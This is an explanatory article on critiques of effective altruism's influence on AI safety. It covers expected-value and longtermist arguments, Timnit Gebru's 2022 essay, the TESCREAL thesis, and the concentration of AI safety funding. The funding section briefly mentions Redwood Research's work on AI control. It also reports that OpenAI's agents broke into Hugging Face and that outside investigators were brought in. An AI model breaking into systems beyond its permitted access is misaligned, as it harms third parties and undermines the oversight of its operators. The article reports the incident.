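# Critiques of Effective Altruism's Role in AI Safety

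## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to fund AI safety?

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It developed in the late 2000s around charity evaluation and Oxford moral philosophy, and many people still associate it with insecticide-treated bednets for malarial regions. From about 2015, its largest donors also funded much of the independent research on AI safety, then a small field with few other funders. Critics object to this funding on several grounds. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for example, argued in 2022 that it distorts AI research.

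In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) divides effective altruism into two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the answer. MacAskill tentatively assumes that "good" means wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The definition does not include an obligation to give or limit the movement to charities backed by trial results. MacAskill points out that randomised trials cannot answer some questions, such as how likely humans are to go extinct in the next two centuries.

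Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, introduced the term in 2002 for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page defines it. A permanent world dictatorship would count even if nobody died. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one.

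The AI risk that worries longtermists most comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. "AI safety" is harder to define. Read literally, it covers any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how people in the field talk. In practice, the term usually refers to the community that grew up around catastrophic risk, which is the one effective altruists funded.

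### How effective altruists choose causes

Effective altruists try to compare causes before looking for a good charity, whereas many donors start with a cause they already care about. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, lays out the method in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour the problem already attracts. Solvability, called "tractability" in older texts, is how much progress extra effort would make. The three factors roughly multiply, so an extra person does ten times as much good on a problem that is ten times as big or ten times as neglected, other things being equal.

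Neglectedness affects how problems rank in this scheme more than a newcomer might expect. The first people into a field take the easiest gains, and 80,000 Hours estimates that if two problems are equally large but one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is about ten times harder. An obscure problem can therefore outrank a famous one of the same size. The guide also warns against backing only work supported by rigorous evidence, since that would rule out research and political advocacy. In its view, a small but realistic chance of enormous success can be enough to justify backing a project.

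AI risk suited this method almost perfectly because it might affect everyone and hardly anyone was working on it. The EA reference page *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records a 2016 scoring of ten cause areas in which risks from AI came first, rated over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which came last. Readers could take a quiz to change the assumptions, and they had good reason to. Field trials supported the bednet estimates, but nobody had ever observed research averting an AI catastrophe, so the thousandfold gap came from multiplying several judgments together.

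### The expected-value argument

The ranking is based on the expected value of each action, which is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up.

Suppose a donor has $100 million. (Every number in this example is invented.) Spending it on bednets would save 20,000 lives for certain. Spending it on AI safety research would lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million, and would otherwise achieve nothing. If extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, the research saves 8,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the bednets. If the donor also counts future people, and expects 100 trillion of them to be born if humanity survives, the research is worth about 100 million lives, or 5,000 times as much as the bednets.

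| Cut in extinction risk (invented) | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people too | Certain lives saved by bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 10 billion | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 100 million | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | about 10,000 | 20,000 |

A donor who counts only people alive today should prefer the research if it cuts the risk by more than one in 400,000, while a donor who also counts future people should prefer it if the cut is more than one in 5 billion. If the cut falls between those thresholds, the two donors disagree because they differ on the moral status of people who do not yet exist. Outside that range they agree, and the only remaining question is how much the research would cut the risk.

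To get from 8,000 lives to 100 million, the donor has to treat a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, expect that humanity would otherwise last a very long time with lives worth living, and rank gambles by expected value alone. Some people reject the first assumption. On some views, morality is about making lives good and gives little reason to create additional good lives, so extinction loses much of its special importance. Thornley's *Summary* of the main academic paper on the subject gives the longtermist answer that badly designed AI might also leave a vast future population living bad lives, which is a loss on any plausible moral view.

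In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill give estimates of the value of AI safety spending that they intend to be cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1 percent or more, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least one in a hundred such catastrophes, cutting the risk by one in 100,000. On their most restrictive estimate of the future population, 100 trillion, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on bednets. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, the AI figure rises to a trillion lives.

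If future people are excluded, though, the same cautious inputs give about 0.008 lives per $100, a third of what bednets achieve, so on these numbers the argument depends entirely on counting future people.

The main philosophical objection is to relying on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill themselves describe a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets "fanaticism". AI adds another problem, because nobody can measure the probability. The donor in the example might have written "one in a million" when the truth was one in ten billion, and would never find out.

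Greaves and MacAskill answer first that refusing such bets also has unappealing consequences. Suppose there is a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a much bigger prize. Anyone who accepts the sure thing at one end but refuses the long shot at the other must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds. Their second answer is that one in 100,000 isn't so tiny. A 35-mile bicycle ride carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't think it's fanatical to wear a helmet.

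The second answer works better for a government or a large foundation than for an individual. A $10,000 donor's proportional share of the effect of that billion dollars is one in ten billion, and the authors concede that things are less clear at that level. The answer also depends on the estimate of one in 100,000 being roughly right, and they admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They list both fanaticism and the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points in their case.

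Many people in AI safety would say that they never needed longtermist arguments. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that effective altruists kept opening with the moral worth of people in the year 30,000 when they could have said that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. If the danger is that close and that large, concern for oneself and one's children is reason enough to act.

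The arithmetic partly supports this. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from human-level AI was 5 percent. If their calculation used 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, assumed the catastrophe would kill everyone, and counted only people alive today, it would give 0.4 lives saved per $100, sixteen times the bednet figure. This result still relies on a guess that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in a hundred. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue from standard cost-benefit analysis that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. They add that the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which no democratic government could ask for.

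The two positions sometimes support different priorities. *A case against strong longtermism* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a counterargument from the forecaster Eli Lifland that work on existential risk is not much more effective than the best near-term charity if future generations aren't counted, so putting it first may require longtermism after all. MacAskill, in a comment on Alexander's essay, called any practical agreement between the two camps fragile because it could change as more money flowed into the field.

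Still, refuting longtermism does not refute the case for AI safety. *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022), on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, rejects the philosophy but treats the belief in serious near-term risk from AI as a separate matter. A critic of the near-term case has to argue that the risk is low or that the money does little to reduce it.

### From web forums to the FTX Future Fund

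People worried about superintelligent machines before effective altruism had a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where AI was a constant subject. Most of this happened outside university computer science. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential AI risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

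The charity side began separately. GiveWell started evaluating charities in 2007. Giving What We Can began asking its members in 2009 to pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours began offering career advice in 2011. The last two wanted a joint parent organisation, and on 3 December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name, choosing the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to MacAskill, the term "effective altruism" comes from that vote. The two strands soon overlapped. The Centre later circulated its definition of the movement, and its endorsers included Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

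Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began as a project inside GiveWell. It advised Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on where to give. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and over the next two years Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI one of its main programmes. Much of the money went on field-building, which means creating a research field where none exists by funding fellowships, conferences, prizes and new organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, was an early recipient. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists the centre among the projects its people helped create, along with alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

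In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill still described Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation with these issues as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. The shift made some sympathetic readers uneasy. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, a critique on the movement's forum, pointed to the AI programme and warned that the "near-term" charities could vanish if the longtermist argument proved persuasive enough.

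A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022 to back projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he meant to give his fortune away, started the fund. Nick Beckstead, one of the seventeen voters in 2011, ran it after working at Open Philanthropy. The fund closed in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt.

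### AI ethics, a separate community

Over the same years, researchers in AI ethics were also studying harm from AI, with little connection to these institutions. Their field centres on documented, present-day harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, that systems already in use cause to identifiable people. In a landmark 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

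*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, with a heavy influence from effective altruism, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system causes harm, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to look at the historical inequities that the data and the surrounding institutions perpetuate. The two groups also understand "alignment" differently, because people in AI ethics want to know whose values the system is supposed to match.

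AI ethics also has its own conferences. The two best-known, the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. The field's money came from universities, technology companies (Gebru co-led an ethics team at Google until December 2020) and general-purpose foundations. When Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, its backers included the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Open Society Foundations.

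The size of the divide between safety and ethics researchers depends partly on how it is measured. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83 percent of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same camp. However, they sorted the papers by keyword, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both sides.

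## What did Timnit Gebru argue in 2022, and how was she answered?

Before this dispute, Gebru was an engineer who worked on bias. She audited face-analysis software with Buolamwini, and she and several colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components, explaining where the data came from and which uses suit it. At Google she co-wrote a paper on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. She and her co-authors warned that the models consumed a lot of energy, picked up biases from their training text and needed datasets too large for anyone to document. According to TIME, their central argument was that the biases came from a decision to put speed before safety.

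In December 2020 Gebru refused a demand to take her name off the paper, and she lost her job. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A year later she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, DAIR studies the poorly paid workers on whom AI companies depend, many of them in the Global South, and Gebru also studies the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI.

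WIRED published Gebru's essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The press was covering Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement, but Gebru (2022) thought that reporters had missed a bigger story. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male group centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley, and wrote that its ideology was now driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". She counted Bankman-Fried, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among its supporters.

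She explained her reasons further in 2023, in a public conversation with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In the transcript, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she traces her dislike of the movement back more than ten years. Someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that Thiel, the keynote speaker, had called AI the most important thing to work on. The person defended this with the longtermist argument about future people, which Gebru thought was ridiculous. But people with such views were then on the fringe of AI, and she could avoid them. By 2023 she felt that they controlled so much of the money and so many of the companies that they kept her from doing her job.

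### The separate claims in her argument

Gebru's case contains at least five claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the others.

Gebru's essay opens by claiming that donors linked to effective altruism drive the research agenda. Testing this causal claim would require knowing what researchers would have worked on without the money. Good evidence would be a group of researchers who changed topic after a grant, or a topic that shrank when its funder disappeared, as the FTX Future Fund did in November 2022. The claim's plausibility also depends on which agenda she means. These donors paid for much of the independent work on catastrophic risk, so they plausibly steered it. But technology companies and universities funded most AI research as a whole, so effective altruists would have had to steer it through the companies' founders and staff.

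Gebru's second claim is that money from effective altruism's backers helped found the companies racing to build AGI. In a 2023 conversation, she described a repeated pattern in which people who feared that others would build AGI badly set out to build it themselves. In her account, Musk and Thiel backed DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others announced that they would save humanity with a more open rival, OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which got most of its early money from Bankman-Fried.

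Investment records can show who paid, but not whether other investors would have stepped in. Gebru also simplifies the story in places. She says that Musk announced his company xAI the day after he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic digest of the paper she later wrote with Torres, puts the gap at three months. Announcing an AI company three months after signing the letter is still odd for someone who wanted a pause.

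The quotation marks around "AI safety" in her title point to a third claim, that companies in the race can ship harmful products and still look responsible by saying they are protecting humanity. Her example is OpenAI, which asked the US Congress for regulation and then said it might have to leave the European Union when the EU moved to regulate AI. The claim is about effects, and it requires that regulators, reporters or customers went easier on a company because of its talk about safety. That could happen even if every founder were sincere, so evidence of sincerity wouldn't refute the claim, but evidence that safety talk brought companies more scrutiny would.

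Her fourth claim, that present-day harms get pushed aside, is partly causal and partly moral. Researchers can measure whether worry about extinction draws attention away from discrimination or labour abuses by counting news stories, grants and laws. Whether it should is a moral question, and the answer depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Gebru's example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She says that when CNN asked him about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. The example is awkward for a critique of effective altruism, because Gebru says in the same conversation that Hinton did not come out of these circles. She blames the influence of his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

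The last claim, that a homogeneous group is making decisions for everyone, is mainly moral. A survey could check the group's demographics, but much of the objection is about authority. It would apply to a diverse set of billionaires too, since nobody chose these people to decide what humanity should fear. Homogeneity adds the suspicion that people with different lives would have picked different dangers. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which maps the criticisms that the ethics and alignment camps make of each other, records a pointed version of this suspicion, that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it hurts everybody else.

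Gebru also attributes the movement's continued funding to its appeal to billionaires. She calls its outlook a secular religion that suits them because they don't have to stop being billionaires or give their wealth to people alive now. They can believe that they are important and that they should think about saving humanity. She says a rich man who accepts this can treat a racial discrimination case at his own factory as a small matter. She may well be right about the appeal, but that doesn't make the warning false, because a true warning could flatter donors just as much.

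### The first replies

Effective altruists discussed Gebru's essay mostly on their own forum. One commenter there took the essay to argue that AI safety research must serve the commercial interests of its rich funders, because the same people had also put money into AI companies. The commenter thought this was a mistake, because a company selling a language model, a shareholder in that company and a researcher who fears such models want different things. The researcher may want the product off the market.

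This objection to the essay's list of supporters has some force. Thiel had spoken at a conference and given money to Yudkowsky's institute, and Musk had called MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Those ties don't make either man's companies projects of the movement. The objection is much weaker for Anthropic, whose founders were safety researchers, developers and shareholders all at once.

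The other part of the reply was that funding does not show capture, since a funder may have liked a project because the researcher already held the same views. A later writer on the forum proposed that a community that funds what it believes in becomes captured when a recipient loses the capacity to produce findings that would threaten the funder, even if no such finding has yet come up. A drug company that pays for the institute evaluating its drugs creates this problem even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest.

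By that standard, judging Gebru's case requires knowing what happens to a researcher who reaches an unwelcome conclusion, and who else would pay that person's salary. Her case can't be proved by a list of grants or answered by pointing to the good character of safety researchers.

Some of those who disagreed with her conceded a lot. The commenter who rejected her inference said she had made a good case about the harm AI was already doing to marginalised communities, and wouldn't have minded if companies had withdrawn large language models from public use and kept them as research experiments. *how to engage with ai 4 social justice actors*, an undated forum post about Gebru's tweets, calls her dismissal from Google unfair and a sign of what happens when a few firms hold unaccountable power over technology. Its author thought researchers like her should be natural allies of effective altruism,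 but doubted that anyone could change Gebru's mind and suggested writing replies for onlookers instead.

In a later discussion, one participant made a more damaging concession, saying that people in AI safety had helped develop the general-purpose models that ethics researchers were complaining about, had mixed freely with the big laboratories, and had always had far more influence over those laboratories than the ethics researchers did. This concession, from someone inside the community, is close to Gebru's second claim. Another forum user said that safety people's posts usually rated fairness research somewhere between useless and very slightly positive. Others insisted that they had only ever seen hostility in the opposite direction. These are individuals' comments, so they show which objections people found persuasive, not what the field as a whole believed.

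### The TESCREAL thesis

By the time of the Truthdig conversation, Gebru and Torres were working on the broader question of why anyone wanted to build AGI. They drafted a paper in 2023 and published it in April 2024 in a special issue of the online journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to limit what computer scientists could say in their own publications.

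The paper's answer was a set of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The dates below follow Globaia.

| Ideology | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can keep growing without limit | The Extropy Institute, 1988 |
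| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake people and transform the world | The word dates from 1991; the Singularity Institute from 2000 |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans and AI should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
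| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

Torres told the Truthdig audience that the acronym started as a way to shorten the draft. Each time the draft mentioned Nick Bostrom, for instance, it had to repeat that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, had helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It needed similar lists for several other people.

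The historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. The first wave of eugenicists tried to control who had children, and from 1909 until 1979 California sterilised people it judged unfit. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Genetic engineering then made possible a second wave, which offered hope of improving people within a single generation and by individual choice. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and trace the other six ideologies back to it. They see the wish to build a superior artificial mind as a continuation of the wish to breed superior people.

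*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four features of these ideologies: shared ancestry with overlapping membership today, a quasi-religious belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and the backing of very rich people. As evidence, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. They acknowledged that many people working on AGI don't share these ideologies, but claimed that the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

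The evidence about attitudes is more relevant than the genealogy. It includes messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and an internal effective altruist scoring system that, according to former member Carla Cremer, deducted points from candidates with an average IQ. Defenders have to answer this evidence directly, but it comes from particular people and documents spread over almost thirty years, and it can't show how common such views are among those who fund or carry out AI safety research.

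### Guilt by association?

Whether an idea is true doesn't depend on who held it earlier. Galton promoted eugenics and also gave statistics the concept of correlation, but his eugenics doesn't discredit research that measures bias in face-recognition software. Likewise, Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether a badly aligned AI could kill everyone.

The claim that these ideologies descend from one another is also weakest for effective altruism. Gebru said in the 2023 conversation that the last part of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) "does not have to be transhumanist", although she thought longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists. She saw the utilitarian habit of maximising something in all seven ideologies. If that is what they have in common, effective altruism could have taken it from moral philosophy rather than transhumanism,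 and probably did, since the movement's early work was on global poverty.

Grouping organizations by association also confuses who received the money. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's company. The recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose executive director advises xAI. A reader skimming the list could wrongly conclude that an effective altruist funder had paid Musk to build AGI.

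A second criticism is that the acronym groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan contrasts Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks AGI would wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. An effective altruist can also worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong complained that he was being described as great friends with cosmists, though he had never met one.

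Some critics of the acronym do not support the movement either. The philosopher Seth Lazar, a critic of longtermism, called the thesis highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Other researchers who are sceptical of AGI as a goal have warned that critics such as Gebru and Torres risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

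Brennan does think the label is useful. American Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant, because both take elections and free speech for granted. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligent life can and should spread to other stars. People in Silicon Valley may not notice these assumptions, but an outsider who has never heard of transhumanism will be confused unless someone explains them. Brennan objects that Torres infers a shared ideology from some shared premises.

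Gebru and Torres answer that the overlap is social as well as intellectual. Gebru explains the single acronym by saying that the groups go to the same conferences and take part in one another's movements. Torres argues that "doomers" and "accelerationists" differ mostly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and that both look forward to digital minds, space colonies and immortality. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* repeats Torres's verdict that the futures envisioned by effective altruists and effective accelerationists are "more or less identical".

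That is a reasonable defence of the label, but the claim that the shared culture causes the race is harder to defend. Gebru uses Galactica, a general-purpose language model, as an example of what is wrong with the field. Meta built it while Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about AGI, was the company's chief AI scientist. Ordinary commercial rivalry seems to have been enough reason to build it. The futurist David Wood reports in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that abstract longtermist considerations don't guide the daily decisions of the technologists he knows in Silicon Valley.

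In *TESCREAL*, a later entry in a reference work, Torres presents the causal claim as history, writing that the AGI race "emerged out of" the movement. This version is easier to defend because the founding stories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do involve these circles. Companies with no such history could still have kept the race going once there was money in it.

Brennan's other main objection concerns thought experiments. Torres often cites Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky chose the specks as worse, and Torres takes this as a sign of what such people might be willing to do. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and that longtermist philosophers mostly treat cases involving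 tiny probabilities as paradoxes they would like to escape. Brennan adds, much as Scott Alexander did, that people who worry about AI risk generally expect powerful AI soon, so the real dispute is about how dangerous that AI would be.

This reply works better against Torres, who worries about what a longtermist might someday justify, than against Gebru, who worries about what AI companies are doing now. Gebru could still be right about data workers in Kenya even if she is wrong about dust specks.

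*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, relies on the thesis to argue that the safety community has deep ties to eugenics. It adds that how this community assesses catastrophic harm has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish.

### Systems for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres also proposed that researchers stop trying to build machines that do everything and build "well-scoped" systems instead. This practical proposal doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and it resembles Gebru's earlier idea about datasheets. If a system has a defined task, engineers can decide in advance what counts as success, test for it and say which uses to rule out. For example, someone building a program to translate Amharic into English can collect sentences, have fluent speakers grade the translations and publish the error rate.

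They argue that nobody can do that for AGI because nobody agrees on what it is. Globaia collects four definitions, which range from outperforming people at most economically valuable work to learning and acting in any environment. No list of tests could cover every use of such a system. Their example is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and do much else. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

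They also think that the pursuit of general systems deprives the alternatives of funding. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. The paper cites studies that found the big models performed poorly in those languages.

A narrow task doesn't make a system harmless. The face-analysis products that Gebru audited with Buolamwini had very narrow tasks. This made it easier to measure how badly the products failed, but companies had still sold them. Gebru has also pointed out that face recognition could do harm even if it worked perfectly, because governments could use it for surveillance.

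General models do undergo some testing, since the developers' safety frameworks call for tests of particular dangers. But such tests can only catch harms that somebody thought to look for, and Gebru's complaint is about the others. Her complaint applies to capable models too, because people find more untested uses for a model as it becomes more capable. They also find more uses that they would hate to give up, and Gebru and Torres are asking them to give up some of these.

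The critics and some of the people they criticize want much the same thing on AGI. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without threatening military force, which Torres attacks Yudkowsky for contemplating.

Others have argued against AGI as a goal on different grounds. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among several critics, but itself argues that talk of AGI has bogged the field down in controversy, when a common goal should have brought researchers together. A reader could accept that argument, or the one about testing, without accepting the eugenics thesis.

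Gebru's proposals for regulators require even less agreement. In the 2023 conversation, she said that AI companies should have to show they hadn't trained their systems on stolen data, that people should have to opt in before a company uses their work, and that the law should make it harder to exploit the workers who label and filter data. She thought existing agencies could do much of this, because for these purposes an AI company is like any other corporation.

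## Who pays for AI safety work, and how concentrated is the money?

Gebru's claim that donors linked to effective altruism drive the research agenda depends partly on how much of the money they supply. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that effective altruism and longtermism "receive outsized resources", and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had put into AI safety. That total comes from a 2023 overview and covers several years of grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than that in 2025 alone.

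### Coefficient Giving's grants

How much more depends on what counts as AI safety.

| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research only | $46 million | $157 million | no figure |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| All public grants from two of Coefficient's funds | no figure | $409 million | about $1 billion (estimate) |

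The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and the second from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The third comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders kept by Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. One of the two funds in that row covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the $409 million probably includes some work that isn't mainly about AI. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some large grants, so the figure could be either too high or too low.

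Growth has been very fast. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, which it announced in July 2026, was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of that is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people who want to enter the field, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025.

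The best-known recipient is probably Redwood Research, which works on "AI control", designing safety measures that still hold if an AI system tries to get around them. Coefficient gave it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as outside investigators. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. By September, Coefficient's grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

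Few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, said a new hire on the AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

Most of the money still comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, which Tuna chairs. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that other donors had contributed more than $100 million in 2024. In 2025 they contributed more than $200 million out of a total of just over $1 billion, so Good Ventures' share was roughly four-fifths. These figures cover all of Coefficient's causes, including malaria and farm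 animals, and the split within AI safety could be different.

### The other donors

Manifund's list is the most complete public account of the other funders. Many of its figures are estimates, particularly for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly Good Ventures |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
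| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | about $1.85 billion | |

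Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. By 1 November, it hadn't published a list of the grants.

The funders in the table are also less independent of each other than they look. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him. In that year's main round, Tallinn supplied $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. The fund had recommended $34.3 million in 2025, so almost all of its growth came from Moskovitz, who was already the field's dominant donor. He is also one of the funders of Lightcone Commons, a new grant round set up by Habryka of LessWrong. Coefficient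 is one of the main supporters of BlueDot, which had itself made more than 1,200 small grants by November 2026.

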